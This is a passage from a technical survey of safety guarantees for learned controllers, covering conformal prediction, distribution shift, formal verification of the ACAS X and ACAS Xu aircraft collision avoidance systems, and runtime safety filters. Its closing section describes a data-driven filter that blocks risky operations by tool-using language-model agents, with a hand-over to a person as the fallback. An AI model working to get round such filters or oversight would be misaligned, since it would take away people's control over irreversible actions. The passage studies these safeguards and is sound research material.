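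The chance that all 300 interval models are valid is only about 97%, too low for a certificate with 99% confidence. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore allow for a few invalid models and treat them as discarded samples. This raises the bound on the risk from 1.5% to 2.7%.

Their drone benchmark has 4,096 states, and 15 unknown parameters describe how the wind pushes the drone off course. The certified probability of reaching the goal without hitting an obstacle was 0.7100, while the true value in the worst of the sampled environments was 0.7110. They then drew 1,000 new environments to see how often the policy's success probability fell below the certified value.

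| Worst environments discarded | Bound on the risk | Share of new environments below the certified value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 5.2% | 2.3% |
| 10 | 7.5% | 5.7% |

If 301 environments come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the worst, so a new one is worse than the previous 300 with probability 1/301, or about 0.3%. This is an average over all possible samples of 300. The 2.7% bound is higher because it also has to cover unlucky samples that happen to miss the bad weather, so the measured 0.3% does not mean that the bound is nine times too high.

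The certificate does not depend on how the policy was trained, and the same procedure certified a reinforcement learning policy at 0.67. The close match between 0.7100 and 0.7110 required up to a million flights in each environment, which is feasible only in simulation. With fewer flights, the interval models become wider and the certified success probability falls, although the 2.7% stays the same. The 300 environments must also be drawn independently, so 300 consecutive days would not qualify.

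### The next run

Engineers often lack a model of the environment but have a program that predicts what will happen and a record of its past errors. *Conformal prediction* turns this record into an error bound for the next run. It requires the errors to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the past errors and the next one is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable.

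With n past errors, the next one is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to n + 1. To cover it with a probability of at least 1 − α, sort the past errors and take

**q = the error with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest.**

With 99 past errors and α = 10%, q is the 90th smallest error. With α = 0.1%, q would have to be the 100th smallest of 99 errors, so no finite bound exists. A finite bound at that level requires at least 999 past errors.

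The 90% is an average over both the next run and the possible sets of past errors used for calibration. An operator has only one calibration set, whose coverage may be higher or lower. With 99 errors, nine calibration sets in ten give coverage between about 85% and 94%. An operator who wants to be 95% confident that coverage is at least 90% can use the 95th smallest error instead of the 90th. This is the scenario calculation with four discarded samples. The two methods therefore use the same mathematics, but the 90% guarantee is usually stated as an average and the scenario guarantee with a confidence level.

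*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal prediction to robots controlled directly from camera images. One neural network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, and a second predicts how the list will change after a command. A third estimates the shape of the region likely to contain the prediction error, and conformal prediction sets the region's size.

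A plan can fail at any of its T steps, so Nath and colleagues use another union bound. To keep the total failure probability at or below δ, they allow each step a failure probability of δ/T. With δ = 10% and 40 steps, that is 0.25% per step, and guaranteeing it requires at least 399 calibration errors. As in the previous section, the planner combines the error regions into a tube. It keeps the whole tube inside the region that the calibration data cover and away from states that a trained classifier marks as forbidden.

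In one simulated task, two robot arms had to move a rope to a target position without touching an obstacle. The new planner avoided the obstacle in every trial and reached the target in 89%. Two variants that used the same networks but left no safety margin for prediction errors avoided the obstacle in 69% and 78% of trials. In another task, an arm had to move a cube while keeping its gripper below 9 cm. The new planner was safe in 94% of trials and the two variants in 25% and 31%. Each task had only 35 trials, so avoiding the obstacle in all of them is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 8%.

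The proof shows that the compressed state stays in the tube with probability 1 − δ. Physical safety also depends on the classifier, which can misclassify a forbidden image as safe. The proof also assumes that the errors during planned motion are exchangeable with those in the calibration data. Nath and colleagues support this assumption by recording calibration runs with random starting states and goals, but a planner does not choose its commands at random. It may tend to select commands whose outcomes the network predicts too favourably, just as the route planner in the first section tended to select routes whose risks were underestimated. Keeping the tube within the calibrated region reduces this problem but does not make the errors exchangeable.

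Recording only the largest error of each run makes the conformal bound cover the whole next run, so δ does not have to be divided by the number of steps. But a run with 40 steps then provides one calibration error instead of 40.

### When the future differs from the data

All these guarantees require some link between the data and future conditions. If the wind changes after the operator has collected the log, the true model may lie outside the confidence set, and the 95% confidence level does not account for this. More data from before the change make the problem worse because they tighten the bound. After 1,000 trials without a crash, the exact bound was about 0.005, and after 10,000 it would be about 0.0005. If the change in wind raises the true crash probability to 0.003, the bound from 1,000 trials still holds, but the bound from 10,000 is false.

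The scenario bound also fails if the operator samples 300 summer days and then flies in winter, and conformal prediction fails if the new errors tend to be larger than the old ones. *Adversarially and Distributionally Robust Virtual Energy Storage Systems via the Scenario Approach* (2025), which certifies the use of parked electric cars as a shared battery, notes that provable guarantees are extremely hard to give without some connection between the old and new distributions. Methods that handle distribution shift therefore start by assuming a limit on how large the shift can be.

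The simplest limit is on how much probability moves between the old distribution of days and the new one. If at most 5% moves, no event can become more than five percentage points more likely, so the scenario bound of 1.5% becomes 6.5%. This limit is safe but crude, because a tiny change in every day's wind may count as moving all of the probability.

The Wasserstein distance handles small changes better because it also takes into account how far probability moves. Pantazis and Chong (2026), in *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, use it to certify reachable sets learned from recorded trajectories. Their program surrounds each recorded trajectory with a margin R and searches for a small set at each time step to contain the widened trajectories. It can leave out some trajectories if this makes the sets much smaller. The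 fewer recorded trajectories lie outside the sets or touch their edge, the lower the bound on the probability that a new trajectory leaves the sets.

The margin also protects against shift. If new conditions displace trajectories by w on average, at most a fraction w/R of them move by more than the margin R, and the margin covers the rest. If the original risk bound, which includes the margin, is ε, the new risk is at most ε + w/R. For a margin of 1 m and an average displacement of 5 cm, the bound rises by five percentage points. A wider margin makes the certificate less sensitive to shift but enlarges the sets, which leaves a planner less room.

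### When the policy changes the data

A policy can also cause the shift. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that must keep clear of a pedestrian. Engineers record how far pedestrians stray from their predicted paths, calculate a conformal radius from these errors, and use it to plan the car's path. If the radius is smaller than before, the car can drive faster or pass closer. Pedestrians react to this, so the new prediction errors are no longer exchangeable with the recorded ones. Recalculating the radius from new recordings changes the car's behaviour again.

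The confidence sets for a fixed environment do not have this problem as long as the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A new policy then changes how often each state-action pair occurs, but not the probabilities of what follows it. Other people are harder to model this way because they may respond to where they expect the car to go, and the model's state may not include that expectation.

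Binny (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, calls this effect *endogenous distribution shift*. He proposes alternating between updating the controller and recalibrating it until neither the controller nor its calibration changes much, and he gives conditions under which this converges. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares this kind of remedy with several others.

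| Repair | What it requires | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Give old data new weights to match the new policy | The ratio of new to old probabilities | Coverage on average over calibration sets |
| Adjust the bound after every error | Feedback after each prediction | The long-run share of errors above the bound |
| Recalibrate until the policy settles | Updates that become smaller each time | Coverage after convergence |
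| Widen the margin before each update | A limit on how strongly others react | Coverage after every update, at a stated confidence level |

Adjusting the bound after each error requires the weakest assumptions. The program raises the bound if the error exceeds it and lowers it slightly otherwise, so the share of errors above the bound settles near the target. This long-run average is a poor substitute for an operator who needs protection on each flight, because if errors exceed the bound on 10 of 100 flights, those could be the 10 flights that took place in a storm.

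Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues widen the margin to allow for changes in the car's driving policy. The car starts with a radius large enough for any permitted way of driving, 2 m in their example. After a series of drives, the engineers calculate the radius that covers the observed errors in predicting pedestrians' movements at the chosen confidence level. Before changing the policy, they add the greatest distance by which the change could displace a pedestrian. For example, if the measured radius is 1.2 m, the new policy changes the car's acceleration by at most 0.5 m/s², and each 1 m/s² can displace a pedestrian by at most 0.8 m, the new radius is 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.6 m. This radius is valid before the car has driven under the new policy.

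This repair provides the strongest guarantee in the table, but only if the 0.8 m figure holds for every pedestrian and every permitted change. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive the figure by assuming that small changes in the car's motion cause only proportionally small changes in the pedestrian's. A pedestrian who crosses in front of a car at 29 km/h but waits for one at 30 km/h violates that assumption.

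## Aircraft collision avoidance, simulated and then proved

Researchers have simulated aircraft collision avoidance systems millions of times and have also tried to prove the same systems safe, so the two kinds of evidence can be compared directly. These systems work in the last minute or so before a possible collision. They track nearby aircraft and issue an *advisory*, an instruction such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more", which the pilot carries out. (Aviation measures height in feet, and 100 ft is about 30 m.)

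Large airliners must carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS, which follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. In the early 2010s the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began funding a successor, ACAS X, which takes its advisories from a computer-optimised table. ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, tells pilots to climb or descend, while ACAS Xu, for unmanned aircraft, can also order turns.

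### An optimised table

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025) explains how the designers computed the table. They treated an encounter as an MDP. For vertical advisories, the state consists of the height difference, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, the previous advisory, and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. In the model, the other aircraft, called the *intruder*, accelerates up and down at random, and the pilot responds after a random delay. A near-collision has a large penalty, while issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory has a small one. A program works backwards from the moment of closest approach to find the advisory with the lowest expected penalty in each state.

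The table is computed with ordinary rather than robust dynamic programming, so it is optimal for one set of probabilities and has no worst-case guarantee. In flight, the system interpolates between table entries, averages the scores over the positions that fit its sensor readings, and issues the advisory with the best average score.

Sometimes the best choice is to issue no advisory. If the intruder is still some distance away at nearly the same altitude, nobody can tell yet which aircraft will end up higher, so waiting a few seconds is better than guessing.

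### Simulated encounters

To evaluate such a table, engineers fitted a statistical model to nine months of radar tracks from much of the continental United States and used it to generate random encounters. They counted near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically of each other. Fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision. The main safety measure is the *risk ratio*, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. Earlier simulations of TCAS give a risk ratio of about 1/8 if one aircraft carries the system, and about 1/62 if both do and both pilots comply.

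The ACAS X team spent 15 months alternating between running simulations and adjusting the table. They also used reinforcement learning to search for the most likely failures. While developing ACAS Xa, they flew 279 scripted encounters with real aircraft, then tried the system for nine months in ordinary operations, which revealed problems in the tracking software.

Simulations can include turning aircraft, noisy sensors and slow pilots in realistic proportions, but by the 3/n bound, even many simulations without a failure cannot rule out rare failures.

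### Safe regions for straight-line flight

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) worked with the ACAS X team on a proof, presented in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. Tracing every possible future from every table entry was infeasible, so they worked out without using the table where each advisory is safe, then compared the table with the result.

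The model assumes that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, that the pilot's own aircraft does not turn, and that the positions and speeds of both aircraft are known exactly. After most advisories, the pilot changes vertical speed at a rate of at least g/4, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The pilot may take a few seconds to respond, and until then may accelerate vertically in either direction at up to g/3.

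Consider the advisory to climb at 1,500 ft per minute, or 25 ft/s:

1. Find the lowest path that a complying pilot could fly. If the pilot responds at once, an aircraft with vertical speed v has gained 25t − (25 − v)²/(2 × g/4) feet after t seconds, once it has reached the required speed.
2. The advisory is safe if the intruder is more than 100 ft below this path for as long as the two aircraft are within 500 ft horizontally.
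3. Every other complying pilot flies on or above this path, so the advisory is safe for them too.

For an aircraft in level flight, the height gain is 25t − 39 ft, which reaches 100 ft after 5.6 seconds. The advisory is safe if a level-flying intruder at the same height takes longer than that to come within 500 ft horizontally. If the pilot takes 3 seconds to respond and meanwhile pushes the nose down at g/3, the aircraft needs about 17 seconds to gain the same 100 ft.

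Jeannin and colleagues proved the general version of this argument with KeYmaera, a program that checks proofs about systems combining discrete decisions with continuous motion. If the system issues each advisory only where it is safe, no near-collision can happen later, however often the advisory changes. The proof holds for any delay and acceleration, so engineers can reuse it when the table changes. It also lets them check safety across all possible futures with a little arithmetic on the present state.

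### Checking 648 billion points

The version of the table examined has 648,591,384,375 grid points, one for each combination of positions, speeds and previous advisory. At each point, a program compared the table's advisory with the safe regions. It recorded a counterexample if the table's advisory failed this test but another advisory would have passed. With a 3-second pilot delay, there were 15.2 billion counterexamples, or 2.3% of all points. At the other 97.7%, either the table's advisory was provably safe or no available advisory was, for instance because the aircraft were already too close. When the pilot responded immediately, 2.4% of points were counterexamples.

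In one counterexample, the two aircraft are 4,000 ft apart horizontally and approach each other at 180 ft/s, so they meet after about 22 seconds. The intruder is 1,200 ft higher and descends at 50 ft/s, while the pilot's own aircraft climbs at 50 ft/s. If both keep these vertical rates, they cross in altitude before they meet and pass about 1,000 ft apart. The table's advisory is "do not climb". The pilot levels off after gaining another 155 ft, the intruder keeps descending, and they pass only 67 ft apart.

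Inspection of the table showed that this fault came largely from an inaccurate estimate of the time until the aircraft meet, and the designers began to improve that part of the system. They also received encounters built from the counterexamples to use as stress tests. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) reports that the ACAS X team had also found a very similar "do not climb" case independently, by simulation.

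Many of the flagged advisories were false alarms. The test required each advisory to be safe even if the pilot followed it forever, but ACAS X can revise its advice every second. It often starts with a mild advisory and strengthens it only if the danger persists. The safe regions also assume the worst permitted pilot behaviour, such as a sudden climb towards the intruder before the pilot starts to comply. When the team replayed flagged encounters on the full system, later advisories resolved many of them.

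The 2016 paper therefore adds a second test, which accepts an advisory if a later one can still prevent a near-collision. Depending on the assumed delays and accelerations, between 32 million and 899 million points failed this test, at most 0.14% of the table. The original test had flagged about 15 billion points, even though this paper applied it only to the roughly 196 billion where no advisory was yet in force. The points that fail the second test deserve more attention, because the table's advisory may remove the last chance of a safe escape when a different advisory would have preserved it.

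Even this comparison does not prove that the table is safe. The system interpolates between grid points, where the best advisory can be one that is not best at any of the surrounding points. So Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison, which took about eight days on 480 processor cores, a thorough test of the table rather than a verification. The proof covers a continuous range of situations, but it applies only to the safe regions, not to the table.

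### Neural networks in place of the table

The tables are too large for most aircraft computers. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), the ACAS Xu table for turns takes more than 2 GB even after the designers reduced it by a factor of about 180, while a current flight management computer has 512 MB of memory. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) describes a proposed replacement that uses 45 small neural networks totaling about 3 MB, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network receives the distance, two angles and two speeds, and scores five advisories: strong or weak turns to either side, and "clear of conflict".

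The networks only approximate the table, so a network could fit it well on average and still make a bad error. Researchers therefore set out to prove properties of the networks, such as that a network always outputs a command to turn when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Each property specifies a region of inputs and the acceptable outputs for that region.

Each network contains 300 artificial neurons. A neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z). If we know whether z is positive for every neuron, the network reduces to a linear function, and a standard optimisation program can check whether any input in the region breaks the property. But 300 neurons allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of signs. Reluplex, a program from 2017, starts without fixing the signs and splits a neuron into two cases only when necessary. Its developers used it to check ten properties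 of the early ACAS Xu networks. Christensen and colleagues note that its computing time grows exponentially with the size of the network.

Many of its successors calculate a range for each neuron and pass the ranges on from layer to layer. Suppose a tiny network computes max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1) for x between 0 and 2, and the property to prove is that its output never exceeds 1.5. The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the ranges give an upper bound of 2. This bound is sound but too loose, because the calculation ignores that both terms depend on the same x. The program can prove the property by splitting the inputs at x = 1, since the output is x in the lower half and exactly 1 in the upper half.

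Such methods have become much faster. The original checks of the ACAS Xu properties took between seconds and days, and some never finished. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) gave programs 116 seconds for each of 186 such checks. The networks remain a standard test, and *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) uses them for a method that bounds how likely a violation is instead of giving a yes or no. (Rounding errors in the verifying programs are a separate problem, which a later section covers.)

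### Why correct decisions may not prevent a collision

All these properties are *open-loop*: they concern a single decision of the network, not what the aircraft does next. Suppose a property requires the network to command a turn whenever an intruder is straight ahead. The network could satisfy this property and still command the turn too late for a slow aircraft, or reverse the command a second later.

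Showing that the aircraft stay apart requires a *closed-loop* property, which covers the whole cycle in which the network issues an advisory, the aircraft move, and the network computes the next advisory from the new positions. The number of possible sequences grows with every cycle, and ACAS Xu also switches networks whenever the advisory changes.

### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove closed-loop safety for all the speeds and positions the networks were designed for. They assumed perfect sensors, instant and exact turns, and an intruder that flies straight. These assumptions favour the system, so if it fails under them, it has a fault that better sensors or pilots would not fix.

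Starting from normal flight and following every possible path forwards would have been a huge task. They started from the near-collisions instead:

1. Divide all near-collision states into small cells by position, speed and heading. The first attempt used 1,267,200 cells.
2. For each cell, calculate exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier under each possible turn command.
3. Round these earlier states to a grid, run the networks on them, and keep the states in which the networks would really have given that command.
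4. Repeat until no earlier states remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft (18.5 km) apart, where the system is not yet active.

If the search from every cell ends before reaching 60,760 ft, the version of the system with rounded inputs is safe. If a search reaches that distance, it has found a complete path from normal flight to a near-collision. Bak and Tran then replayed that path with the original networks, without rounding, and usually found a real failure within a minute.

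In one failure, the aircraft turns as soon as a fast intruder comes within range but is too slow to get out of the way. In another, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks turn it back, causing a near-collision that would not have happened without the system. Bak and Tran point out that a good risk ratio can conceal such cases, because a system can prevent more collisions than it causes. In a third failure, the command switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near-collision, just as the angle to the intruder jumps from −180° to 180°. Bak and Tran suspect this jump in the input caused the failure.

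For comparison, they ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random simulations, first with both aircraft at the same height and then with their altitudes converging. Each batch was as large as the simulation study originally used to assess the networks.

| | Same height | Altitudes converging |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per batch of 1.5 million simulations | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Highest own speed in any simulated failure | 452 ft/s | 343 ft/s |
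| Highest own speed in a failure reported from the backward search | 882 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

At the same height, the simulated failures mostly involved a slow aircraft, averaging 133 ft/s, and a fast intruder, averaging 998 ft/s. The slowest intruder in these failures flew at 928 ft/s, but the backward search found a failure with an intruder flying at only 390 ft/s. An engineer who relied on the simulations might have concluded that only very fast intruders were dangerous.

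With converging altitudes, about 93% of batches would contain no failures. After one such batch, a tester could use the 3/n bound to claim that at most two in a million of these encounters fail. The claim would be correct even though the networks would still steer some aircraft into a near-collision. Neither figure measures the risk in service, because the simulations sampled speeds and angles uniformly from the whole permitted range, and real encounters are not distributed that way.

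Most of the failures found had involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran then restricted the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s. With a finer grid, they proved the version with rounded inputs safe by checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. The proof failed for speeds between 950 and 1,000 ft/s, and further refinement led to a real failure of the original networks at 964 ft/s.

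The proof applies only to networks with the rounding step, which a manufacturer could build into the product. It also checks for collisions only once a second. The certified range is of little practical use, because 1,000 ft/s is about 1,100 km/h, faster than airliners normally cruise. The experiment still shows that an exhaustive closed-loop check of networks of this size is feasible.

These networks were compressed versions of an early ACAS Xu prototype, so their failures are not evidence of faults in the tables that the aviation industry later adopted as standards.

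### Proofs without a time limit

An open-loop check can establish closed-loop safety if it tests the right property. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, took that property from the safe regions of Jeannin and colleagues. The earlier proof guarantees that a flight of any length will have no near-collision as long as every advisory is safe in the state where it is issued. The remaining step is to show that the network chooses such an advisory in every state the proof covers, which is a property of single decisions.

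The safe regions have curved boundaries, but the fast network verifiers accept only straight ones. Teuber and colleagues enclose each curve between straight lines, run a standard verifier, and then check each apparent violation against the exact curve. In one case, this last check turned an inconclusive result into a proof.

The method was applied to networks that give vertical advisories, one for each previous advisory, with an intruder in level flight. Two of the eight networks examined were proved safe, those for the previous advisories "do not climb" and "do not descend", in about 20 minutes each. The other six were unsafe. For each of these, the program listed every region containing counterexamples, between 5,259 and 49,428 regions per network, in roughly four to five and a half hours. In one example, the pilot has been told to climb at 1,500 ft per minute or more, the network then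 orders a descent at the same rate, and a near-collision follows six seconds later.

The analysis does not cover the network's decisions to issue no advisory. When intruders could climb or descend, a partial search found counterexamples even for the two networks that were safe against intruders in level flight. The method is also as strict as the original safe regions, so some of the listed regions may contain advisories that the system would correct in time.

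### Standards, competitions and repairs

The standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE have since published specifications for ACAS Xa and ACAS Xu, and the FAA has issued an order on how manufacturers should build ACAS Xa equipment. According to Katz and colleagues, ACAS X still takes its advice from an optimised table, and the committees judged it by simulation results. Using neural networks to make the table smaller remains a proposal.

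Christensen and colleagues propose handling the networks' errors by storing them. Their program runs a network at every grid point and lists each point where the network's output differs from the table. During flight, the system checks this list first and uses the network only if the current state is not on it. In the best designs, the network matched the table at at least 97% of points. For a simplified system that commands turns, the network and list together used nearly a thousand times less space than the table. The combination matches the table at every grid point, so it reproduces any faults in the table, and nothing is guaranteed between grid points.

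Verifying a network in a control loop is still hard, and an annual competition is devoted to it. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 round, in which four programs attempted 12 problems. In one problem, networks issue vertical advisories to an aircraft that is descending at one of four speeds, with an intruder 129 to 133 ft below it. One program, CORA, analysed each speed twice, once with a pilot who always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations and once with a pilot who always chooses the worst. It proved three of the eight cases safe and found violations in the other five, taking about a fifth of a second or less for each. These cases are far easier than the ones Bak and Tran attempted, because the initial heights span only 4 ft and the period is ten seconds. A violation means only that the aircraft come within 100 ft vertically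 while they are still at least 15 seconds from losing their horizontal separation.

When a proof fails, engineers need to know what to change. Retraining the whole network may introduce new faults elsewhere, and the decision that caused the collision may have come many steps earlier. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, propose a method for repairing controllers that divide the possible states into cells and take one fixed action in each. The program computes reachable sets forwards until one of them touches an unsafe state. It then goes back step by step until it finds a cell where a different action would allow a safe continuation, changes only that cell's action, and repeats the verification.

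Kresse and colleagues tested the method on cruise control, spacecraft docking and a car that must avoid an obstacle, but not on aircraft collision avoidance. The car's original controller had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, yet the verifier found a possible collision after three steps, so it could not certify the controller. The program repaired the controller in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells. The simulated car had almost never entered some of the repaired regions. Those regions may have contained real failures too rare to appear in 1,000 runs, or the reachable sets may have included states the car could never reach.

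## Runtime filters that carry the guarantee

Verifying and repairing a complex controller takes a lot of work, and engineers must repeat much of it whenever they retrain the controller. They can avoid this by leaving the controller unverified and placing a *runtime filter* between it and the machine. The filter blocks or replaces any action that could take the system outside a certified set of states. If the filter is correct, the safety specification holds whatever the controller proposes, so only the filter needs a proof.

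### The Simplex architecture

The idea is older than controllers trained from data. In the 1990s, engineers at Carnegie Mellon University developed Simplex, a design for changing control software safely while the system is running (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998, *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture*). Lui Sha, one of these engineers, turned it into a general principle in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Crenshaw (2008) describes the result as combining two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

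*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the principle with sorting. In its example, engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot do the same for a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list, but not add, delete or change any items. A timer limits how long it may take, and a simple check tests whether the result is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list. The output is always correct regardless of how the fast sorting is done, even if a person does it by hand.

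Commands to a machine are harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether a command is the right one. Simplex allows a command only if the simple controller could still keep the system stable after the command has run. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has sophisticated control software and a second controller based on the older 747's. The sophisticated software should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the second controller can handle.

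### One cycle

The car from the earlier example needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s with the worst brakes in its uncertainty set. A learned policy now drives it, and a filter checks the policy's commands ten times a second. The obstacle is 53 m away.

1. **Proposal.** The policy asks to accelerate at 3 m/s².
2. **Check.** After a tenth of a second, the car would be 51 m from the obstacle and travelling at 20.3 m/s. It would then need 51.4 m to stop (10.2 m in the half-second before the brakes act and 41.2 m while they slow it down), so the command fails the check.
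3. **Replacement.** A Simplex filter would now switch to full braking. A less intrusive filter looks for the permitted command closest to the proposal. Holding the speed at 20 m/s leaves a gap of 51 m, which is enough, so the car cruises.
4. **Fallback.** In the next cycle, cruising would leave only 49 m. The filter orders full braking, and the car stops in time.

If the policy had proposed cruising, the filter would have passed the command unchanged. After intervening, some filters return control to the policy as soon as its commands are safe again, while others keep the fallback active until a separate condition is met.

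### The fallback condition

The guarantee depends on the set of states the filter permits. No permitted state may violate the safety specification, and **from every permitted state there must be a fallback that keeps the system within the permitted set, under every model in the uncertainty set.** The filter passes a command only if all the states it could lead to are permitted. A system that starts in a permitted state therefore stays in one, whatever the policy commands, because at each step either the command has passed this check or the fallback takes over.

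The permitted set therefore excludes states that are safe only for the moment. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall.

The fallback depends on the machine. A car or a hovering drone can come to rest. An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, but it can fly in circles over clear ground, and a spacecraft can enter an orbit that keeps it away from other spacecraft. Engineers usually find a small set of these safe end states first, then permit every state from which a simple backup controller can safely reach one.

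The fallback must also be available when the filter switches to it. Sha lists three things to verify: faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller, the simple controller always gets its computing time, and it works despite all the faults the engineers assumed were possible.

### Shields and predictive filters

Policies that learn by trial and error particularly need filters because they try bad actions while they learn. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a filter, called a shield, from a safety rule and a coarse model of the surroundings. They solve a game in which the surroundings may do anything the model allows. The shield permits an action only if the system can still avoid every violation of the rule afterwards.

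One example is a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre per second can flow out at any time. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Opening it could add 6 litres before it can close again, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres. For the same reason, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres. Within these limits, a learning program can look for the most energy-efficient way to run the tank, without anyone modelling how the energy use of the tank's heater depends on the water level.

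The shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can correct unsafe choices afterwards. If it corrects them, the learner may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks an action only if that action could lead to a violation in some system consistent with the coarse model. The safety guarantee no longer holds if the real system does something the model excludes. For example, if 3 litres per second flowed in, opening the valve at 93 litres could make the tank overflow.

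For complicated machines, computing the permitted set in advance may be infeasible. The filter can instead simulate the backup controller from the state that a command would lead to. It passes the command if the simulated path stays safe and ends in a known safe state. A *predictive safety filter*, which Wabersich and Zeilinger described in 2021, searches for a safe plan whose first command is as close as possible to the proposed one. Like the tube planner described earlier, it can fall back on the rest of its last valid plan. Hobbs and colleagues note that forecasts can become less accurate as the backup path gets longer, and that a simulation that checks separate moments can miss a violation between them.

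### A filter for software agents

All these filters need a model of what the system can do. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) uses logs to build a filter for software agents based on language models. Such an agent repeatedly chooses an operation, such as reading or deleting a file, and looks at the result before choosing the next. Some operations are irreversible. Companies also replace the underlying language model every few months, so a proof about one model would soon be out of date.

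The agent's full state is everything it has read and done so far, which is far too much to analyse. Baheri and Wei reduce it to a few yes-or-no facts chosen by an engineer, such as whether the agent may write files, whether it is in a protected directory, and whether an irreversible operation has taken place. Four such facts give at most 16 combinations. The actions are a fixed list of operation types, including HALT, which hands control to a person and ends the task. They assume that halting is always possible and always safe, so it serves as the fallback in every state where no harm has occurred yet.

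The next step is to estimate, for each state-action pair, how likely each next state is. The distance bound from the section on data assumes a fixed number of trials, but how often an agent uses an operation depends on earlier outcomes. Baheri and Wei solve this by fixing a sample budget n for each pair before anyone looks at the logs, then using only the first n outcomes. If a pair has fewer than n, they ignore the estimate and allow every distribution over the operation's possible outcomes. The engineer has to list those outcomes, and the certificate can be false if the list omits one, whereas extra outcomes only weaken it.

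The risk calculation is the robust recursion with one change: it assumes that the policy always picks the most dangerous action the filter permits, instead of searching for the policy with the lowest worst-case risk. With confidence 1 − δ over the draw of the logs, the result is an upper bound on the risk of every policy behind the filter, including one that remembers the whole conversation or acts at random. A company can therefore install a new language model without recalculating the bound, provided that the software environment and the definition of harm stay the same.

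Permitting only HALT gives a risk of zero but makes the agent useless. To choose which actions to forbid, the program therefore starts by permitting everything and forbids one action at a time until the bound meets the target. It starts with actions that a competent agent would rarely need and that, when forbidden, reduce the risk a lot.

### Tests on a grid and in a file system

The first test used a 7 × 7 grid with an unsafe block of nine cells in the middle. The agent had to cross from one corner to the opposite one, and each move had a 16% chance of slipping. Without a filter, the worst policy was almost certain to enter the block within 16 steps. Baheri and Wei used 12,000 logged runs to compute a filter with a certified risk of 0.072, below the target of 0.10. The true probabilities were known in this test, so they could also calculate the exact worst-case risk, which was 0.009.

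The certificate was therefore valid, but the certified risk was eight times the true risk. Most of this gap came from the limited data. Recomputing the certificate from 120,000 runs lowered the certified risk for the same filter to 0.023. Baheri and Wei also built new filters from 100 independent sets of logs at each of two sample sizes, and the true risk never exceeded the certified risk.

The second test used a small simulated file system in which an agent had to make an authorised change to a protected directory after obtaining confirmation. Baheri and Wei built five filters from the logs of 4,000 runs of a competent agent that never took either of the two routes to harm. They then tested each filter against the most harmful policy it permitted.

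| How the filter decides | Certified risk | Risk under the worst-case policy | State-action pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the estimated probabilities | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Considers only the agent that produced the logs | 0, for that agent only | 1 | 0% |
| Forbids pairs seen fewer than 10 times | none | 0 | 80.2% |
| Uses Bayesian estimates | 0 | 0 | 8.3% |
| Uses Baheri and Wei's confidence sets | 0 | 0 | 4.2% |

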